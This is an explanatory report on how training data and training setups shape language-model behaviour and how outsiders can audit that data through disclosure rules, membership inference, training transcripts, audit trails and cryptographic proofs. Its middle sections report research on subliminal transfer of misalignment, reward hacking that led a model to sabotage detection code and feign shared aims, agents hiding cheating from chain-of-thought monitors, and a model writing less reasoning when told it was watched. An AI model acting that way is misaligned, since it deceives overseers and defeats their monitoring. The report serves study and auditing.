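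The rates depend heavily on the model and on which questions researchers choose, so nobody can yet calculate from a dataset how badly a model will behave. Even so, an auditor who found concealed bad advice in a company's fine-tuning data today would have good reason to test the model on unrelated subjects. Hardly anyone would have thought to do that in early 2025. Auditors could have read the data just as easily then, but experiments had not yet shown that such data can make a model misbehave on other subjects.

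### A trait carried by numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data in which nobody could find it, unlike concealed flaws in code, which an expert can see. The team told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. A copy trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no such change.

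The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. The teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students.

The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both models had started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, which any capable model should be able to read. Cloud and colleagues also tested for such a message by asking language models to detect the trait in the data, and by putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method worked.

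A model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, shows why a shared starting point matters. Let its output on the number task be *w*₁ + *w*₂ and its liking for owls be *w*₁. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1). Owl training moves the teacher to (2, 1), so its output on the number task rises from 2 to 3. The student then trains to output 3. Both weights affect this output equally, so training raises both to 1.5. The student's liking for owls rises from 1 to 1.5, although it trained only on the number task.

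A student that starts from different weights, say (0, 4), has an initial output of 4. Training on the same data as the first student brings its output down to 3 by lowering both weights, to (−0.5, 3.5), and its liking for owls falls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *δ* be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let *g* be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, at the shared starting point. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *g* · *δ*, so one small training step of size *η* moves the student's weights by

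*s* = *η*(*g* · *δ*)*g*.

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

*s* · *δ* = *η*(*g* · *δ*)²,

which cannot be negative because it contains a square. Imitating the teacher on any input at all therefore never moves the student away from it, to a first approximation. The proof covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size.

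The effect is also fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But developers often train a new model on text from an older model in the same family, which may well share its starting weights. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output adds that model's unknown sources to the new model's own. Subliminal learning adds to this worry because the older model's traits might pass on even if someone checked every word of its output. A useful training record would have to list the model that wrote each synthetic text and the weights that model started from.

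### Leaving hazardous text out

Training data is a more reliable guide to what a model will not know. A model that was never trained on a text has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, whereas most unlearning methods appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and others on text without material that could help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the text, they used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to decide which to remove. This added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about the hazardous subjects, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

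In a harder test, the team tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models trained on the unfiltered data and then given other safeguards. This resistance is an advantage for a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot stop people from training them further.

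Filtering the training data did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. So the training data indicates what a model can recall, but not what it can do with a search engine. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science, a possibility that experiments on small models can't test.

Filtering by subject works for knowledge because developers can name the subject in advance. Behaviour is harder to filter for, since the insecure code in Betley's experiment would have passed any filter for hostile opinions about humans. Researchers can still influence behaviour through pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving well gave misaligned answers in 9% of cases, compared with 45% without them. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made misaligned answers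 more common. The team wrote these documents for the experiment and gave them much more weight than they would have in ordinary web text, so the figures do not measure how much existing stories about rogue machines affect a commercial model.

### Scoring examples before training

A filter that checks only the text misses problems that depend on how a particular model will respond to it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used the model's activations to find troublesome examples before training on them. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, the team gave a model instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it, and took the difference between the average activations. They did this for evil, flattery and inventing facts in two open-weight models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

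To score a training example, they compared the answer in the data, *y*, with the answer the model would have given by itself, *y*′:

score = (*h*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*, *y*′)) · *v*.

Here *x* is the prompt, *h* is the model's average activation over the answer, and *v* is the persona vector scaled to length 1. For example, the vector for flattery might be *v* = (0.6, 0.8). If the answer in the data has activations (3, 2) and the model's own answer has (1, 1), their overlaps with *v* are 3.4 and 1.4, so the score is 2. We subtract the overlap of the model's own answer because some prompts produce flattery from any model. If a user asks for a toast to a retiring colleague, both answers might overlap with *v* by about 3.4. The score would then be near zero, which is correct because the example teaches the model nothing new.

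Datasets with higher average scores produced models that showed more of the trait. The method also worked on individual examples from a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Training on the highest-scoring examples increased a trait, even after another language model had removed the answers that openly displayed it. Some of the examples that encouraged models to make things up were confident answers to vague questions, which a reviewer might easily approve.

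Persona vectors thus catch some examples that a reader would miss, but computing the score requires both the data and access to the model that will train on it. The score also covers only traits that somebody has thought to define, so an auditor checking for flattery and fabrication would have no score for other traits the data might teach.

### The same reward with a different instruction

Two models can also learn different things from the same training tasks, partly because a reward often fits several rules. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that trained on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A complete record of its training would show that both rules earned the same reward, but not which one the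 program had learned.

Something similar happens when a chatbot learns programming by reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for passing tests, and it can sometimes pass by tampering with them. Earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted is called reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating.

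Researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew had loopholes. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations made its chat answers look fine, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

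In the most informative comparison, researchers changed only the instructions that came with the tasks. In one version, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting. As with the class on computer security, the action's effects depended on whether it was allowed.

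A public summary might describe both training runs as "reinforcement learning on programming tasks." Even a full list of the tasks would not reveal the difference between them if it left out the instructions. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the team taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating would work. It does not show how much reward hacking in ordinary training affects a commercial model.

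### When graders can read the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. In earlier work, OpenAI used a second model to monitor an agent's reasoning and actions on programming tasks. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests, and it caught two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training tasks. OpenAI then lowered the agent's reward when its reasoning mentioned cheating. The agent still cheated in many cases but stopped writing about it, so the monitor became less useful.

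If the automated grader that assigns rewards can see a model's reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good to the grader over reasoning that reveals what the model is about to do. Whether the grader had this access therefore matters when deciding how far to trust the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The company's guidelines include hiding step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

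Developers can break this rule without knowing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic disclosed these errors itself, and its risk report did not rely much on the written reasoning.

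Redwood Research suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024,

or about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have found it less than 1% of the time. Redwood Research proposes another check that a program could run on a large scale, which is to change the reasoning in a training episode, leave the rest alone, and see whether the reward changes.

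It's not clear how much harm the exposure did. One Redwood researcher guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause. He thinks the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training that improves the answers also changes how they reason. The effects could spread if a company starts training its next model on an affected model's reasoning.

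Keeping the grader away from the reasoning may not be enough either. OpenAI measures how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". It treats a low score as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long stretches of reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 1.7% and 16.1%. These three figures are comparable with one another, but the March figure comes from longer reasoning, on which models generally do worse.

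Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring it. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning, so a monitor would have seen only its actions.

You could not have predicted this just from knowing that a model went through reinforcement learning. The study described in The Decoder found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this kind of control more than tenfold. Eight months later, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. Both findings may be true, for different models or training methods, but someone who knew only the earlier March result would have expected the wrong trend.

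Pretraining also matters. Wang and colleagues found that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Both measures are imperfect proxies for what developers want to know, which is whether a monitor would catch real misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now evaluates this during training and before deploying a model.

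## What outsiders can find out about training, and whether they can check it

Most of what is known about the training of commercial chatbots comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic, for example, reported that mistranslated conversations were behind Claude's Russian replies and that its graders saw reasoning by mistake. Outsiders usually depend on what a developer chooses to publish, and they often cannot tell whether it is complete or even true.

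### Who needs to know what

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want companies to ask who will read a disclosure and what decision it could inform. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises the organization. Their advice is still sensible, because outsiders want quite different facts from one another.

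A hospital buying a chatbot to answer patients' questions wants to know whether the model was trained on the medical test it scored well on, and whether the training data included the languages its patients speak. An auditor looking for a hidden fault needs the training examples themselves, along with the instructions and reward rules used with them. A regulator needs comparable information from every company and the power to demand more.

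A novelist has the narrower question of whether a particular book was in the data. Someone whose medical records leaked onto a website wants to know whether a model trained on them and how to get them removed. A list of broad categories, such as "books" and "web pages", may help the hospital a little but will not answer either person's questions.

### Datasheets and provenance audits

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form of documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its performance and intended uses. The creators of a dataset would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it should and should not be used for, and who will maintain it. Some questions concern the people in the data, such as whether they consented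 and can withdraw consent. Gebru and colleagues wanted the creators to write the answers themselves rather than have software do it, hoping this would make them think about their choices.

A datasheet is only as reliable as its author, and its contents can get lost when other people copy the dataset or merge it into a larger one. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets of the kind used for fine-tuning back to their original sources and licences. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of them, and the error rate in the licence information was above 50%. A developer who relied on this information could break a licence without knowing it.

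In 2024 the group examined the terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply text to common training collections, along with the files that list what automated crawlers may copy from each site. In a single year, sites that supplied about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, had barred crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the figure was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection. Any record of training data should therefore include the date of collection, since a page that was open to crawlers in 2019 may have been closed by 2024.

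### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

These audits were possible because the datasets were public. LAION-5B shows how much can depend on that. LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022. It contained 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Because he could not legally collect and view the images, he used LAION's own scores for unsafe content to pick out suspicious links, and services that hold digital fingerprints of known abuse images checked them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

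About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect. A random sample of 10,000 images would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of containing even one, and a summary of sources would not have revealed them, so Thiel needed the whole list. His count is probably too low, because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching works best on images the authorities already know about.

If a company had gathered the same images privately, no outsider could have done this work. Nobody outside the companies knows whether closed image collections contain similar material. A company can run the same fingerprint check itself, but the public cannot verify the result. Openness also created a problem, because LAION had given everyone who downloaded the dataset links to illegal images and could not recall the copies.

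### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then dispute their scores.

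The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies did especially badly on training data, earning 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired it and 15% of the points for its properties. The points for properties cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description would let someone reproduce it.

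| Company | How it acquired its data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although newspapers have reported many licensing deals. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which the hospital would need to know to judge a test score. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish their models' weights but averaged about 30 points overall, so publishing weights did not guarantee openness about data.

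The average had been 58 the year before, but the drop overstates the decline in transparency because the team replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. Participation is better evidence of a change in attitude. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

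The index also measures whether a company has published an answer, and the scorers could not compare that answer with the actual data.

### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) points out that the requirement covers any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained.

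Providers have to use a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The provider identifies the model and ticks a range for the amount of text, up to "more than 10 trillion tokens". It describes its sources by type: public datasets, licensed or other private data, pages it crawled, data from its own users, and text generated by other models. It must name a public dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same kind, such as text or images. For crawled pages, it lists the top 10% of domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies. It also explains how it respected requests not to use copyrighted work and how it removed illegal content.

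Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, filled in the template for SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The model trained on about 11 trillion tokens, mostly from public collections such as FineWeb-Edu, which contains filtered web pages, and The Stack, which contains computer code. Readers can download the named collections and search them for a particular page. But the template doesn't require training data to be available for download, so a company that had bought or crawled all its text could complete every field without letting anyone see any of it.

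The thresholds also let providers leave out a lot. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens of public text, the 3% threshold is 330 billion tokens, so the provider would not have to name English Wikipedia, which has roughly 5 billion words. A reader who knows only that a model used more than 10 trillion tokens could not tell whether it used 11 trillion or 50 trillion. A novelist whose website is outside the top 10% of domains would not find out whether it was used. If the novelist's book appeared on a listed site, the novelist would learn only that the company had taken something from that site.

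Still, the name of a source can be enough if other people have studied it. If the developers of an image generator had to name LAION-5B, anyone could connect the generator with Thiel's findings. The summary is much less useful for predicting a model's behaviour, because it does not cover the order of the training data or the rules for rewards, and it can miss poisoned documents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

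The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

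It first used its powers later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received formal requests about their training data and copyright compliance because they had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. A company that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if the reply is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

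So the AI Office can act fairly easily against a missing summary, but a false one is harder to detect. According to the Act's preamble, the Office should monitor compliance without going through the training data work by work. The most likely source of evidence may be an employee who has seen both the data and the summary. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a confidential tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints.

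### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The developer must also say whether it bought or licensed any of them. There is no official template, so companies can comply with very different amounts of detail. The statute sets no penalty of its own, which leaves enforcement to California's general laws on business conduct.

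Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, that forced publication would take its property without compensation, and that the law compelled it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

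### Why developers withhold the details

The trade-secret argument is stronger for some details than for others. The team behind Olmo 3 trained many tiny models to find the best mixture of topics, and a competitor who could copy the mixture would save that expense. A list of the main sources reveals much less. Hohensinner and colleagues also give economic and proprietary concerns as the reasons developers keep the origins of their data secret. IBM disclosed all the information about data that the index covers, and it remains in business. But it estimates that its model cost about $10 million in total, so it may have had less to lose than a company with a leading chatbot.

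The risk of lawsuits is probably just as important a reason for secrecy. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and Wan and colleagues think that such lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their data. That doesn't justify the secrecy, because rights holders can't ask a court to rule on a possible infringement they can't find out about. A company may reasonably worry, though, that an accurate list of its training data will attract weak claims as well as strong ones.

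Privacy is a good reason not to publish the raw text, which may include addresses, medical details and leaked private messages. That concern hardly applies to how much text there was, which languages it was in, or when the company collected it.

Some developers cite security as a reason to withhold information about training. Someone who wants to poison a model would benefit from knowing which sites its developer crawls, although the largest sites are easy to guess. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security for withholding information on some indicators, yet both describe how they protect their weights from theft. Developers could probably give a general description without helping an attacker much.

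One compromise is to show the data only to auditors or courts. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers and experts searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper had requested. Controlled access let the newspaper search the data itself, which no public summary would have allowed, but the process was slow, expensive and dependent on the company being sued.

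An auditor could also search the training data for books or photographs on behalf of people who can't afford a lawsuit. The public would then have to trust the auditor, who would still have to verify that the company had handed over the files it actually used.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, and the only cooperation it needs from the developer is access to the model's probabilities. A model usually predicts text it has trained on better than text it has not, so an unusually low prediction error suggests that the text was in the training data. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so better versions of the test compare the error with another model's error on the same text, or with the error on a slightly altered copy.

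These tests work poorly on large language models. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public. In most cases, a test had less than a 0.6 chance of ranking a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, where guessing gives 0.5. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger method that requires training many comparison models, some with up to a billion parameters. Even then, the chance was below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

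Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts a model trained on and 10% of the texts it did not. An investigator checks 10,000 books, of which 1,000 were in the training data. The test flags 200 of those and 900 of the others, so about four in five of the flagged books were not in the training data.

In practice the investigator would not even know the 10%. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that measuring the rate of false accusations requires an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the text, and no outsider has one. Some early tests seemed accurate because the researchers compared older texts from the training data with texts written after training ended, so the tests may have detected only the difference in age.

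A rights holder who plans ahead can get better evidence. Before publishing a web page, she writes 1,000 random sentences of the same form, picks one at random and puts it on the page. Later she checks which of the 1,000 sentences the model predicts best. If the model never trained on the page, her sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first, so she knows the rate of false accusations. The test needs few queries and little computing power, but it can't help with books already published. A negative result also proves little, because a model might train on the page without memorising the sentence.

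### Rerunning parts of the training

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a more thorough check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). It needs the developer's cooperation, because the developer must give the auditor a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether this transcript could have produced the final weights.

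The protocol uses cryptographic hashes to keep the developer from rewriting the transcript later. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The developer publishes the hashes during training and hands over the files afterwards. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data. Otherwise it could try many orders and choose one that favours a particular result.

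The auditor reruns the training between some pairs of checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's. They should match closely but not exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor can check only a sample. If the developer falsified one stretch out of 1,000 and the auditor reruns 20 at random, the chance of catching it is 2%.

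Another test covers more of the run and takes less computation, because the auditor only has to run the saved models, not train them. For a short time, a model predicts text it has just trained on better than other text. Suppose that between two checkpoints its prediction error falls from 3.10 to 2.95 on the passages the transcript lists for that stretch, but only from 3.10 to 3.08 on similar passages it does not list. The extra fall of 0.13 suggests that the listed passages were used in training. If the developer had listed harmless text in place of what it actually used, the extra fall should not appear.

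This test is better at detecting text that the developer falsely claims to have used than small amounts of text that it used but didn't disclose. A few hundred secret documents would probably escape both checks. The experiments used small models, including a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and some of the Pythia models, none much larger than a billion parameters. The auditor also needs the complete training data, so the developer has to trust the auditor with any data it would rather keep secret.

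### Records that nobody can quietly change

Other proposals would have companies keep better records from the start. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later the bank wants to know which version of the model was running, what data it had trained on and who had approved it. In many companies those facts are scattered across emails, settings files and the engineers' experiment logs.

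An audit trail records the events of a model's development in one ledger as they happen. For pretraining, it would record where each part of the data came from, how the developer collected and filtered it, under which licence, and which version went into which training run. It would also record decisions, such as why someone approved a doubtful source. Unlike a datasheet, which describes a dataset at one moment, an audit trail shows what changed between versions.

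Each entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changes are visible. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and repairing entry 41 breaks the link to entry 42. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote each entry. The company could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again undetected, unless a regulator or another outsider keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint.

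Such a trail can prove that nobody has altered an entry since that copy was made, but not that the entry was true or that the company recorded everything. A dataset described as "licensed news articles" could be pirated, and the fingerprints would still match. Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra work as modest and have published software for it, but their demonstration is a proof of concept, not a trial on the training of a leading model.

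### Proof without seeing the data

A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove a statement about its training without showing anyone the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning. It shows that the company made the model from a public starting model, with a declared procedure, using data from a list fixed in advance.

The company first takes a fingerprint of every file. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, takes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. It publishes that one. Changing any file would change the published fingerprint. To show that a file is on a list of a million, the company needs to reveal only about 20 of the intermediate fingerprints. For each training step, a program produces a mathematical proof that the new weights follow from the old ones and from data on the list.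 The proofs can also enforce a limit on how much of the data comes from a certain source. A final proof combines the proofs for all the steps.

The company does almost all of the work. Akgül and colleagues report that each step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take between 4.7 and 8.7 hours. The final proof is a file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone could check in under 200 milliseconds. The method also replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised a common measure of the model's prediction error by 2–3%.

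The team took these measurements itself, and the paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so independent replication would be especially valuable. The tests used passages of 2,048 tokens and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The proof doesn't cover the starting model's pretraining. Like an audit trail, it also can't show that the listed files are what the company claims.

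Proving how all of a network's weights were trained takes far more computation. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. The larger Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens.

Engineers are therefore looking for evidence that is easier to produce. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 engineers discussed options that included rerunning parts of a computation, attaching sensors to the hardware, and using chips with a protected area that can sign a statement about which program they ran. A signed statement is much easier to produce than a mathematical proof, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Akgül and colleagues add that protected chips alone can't settle a dispute about which data a company used.
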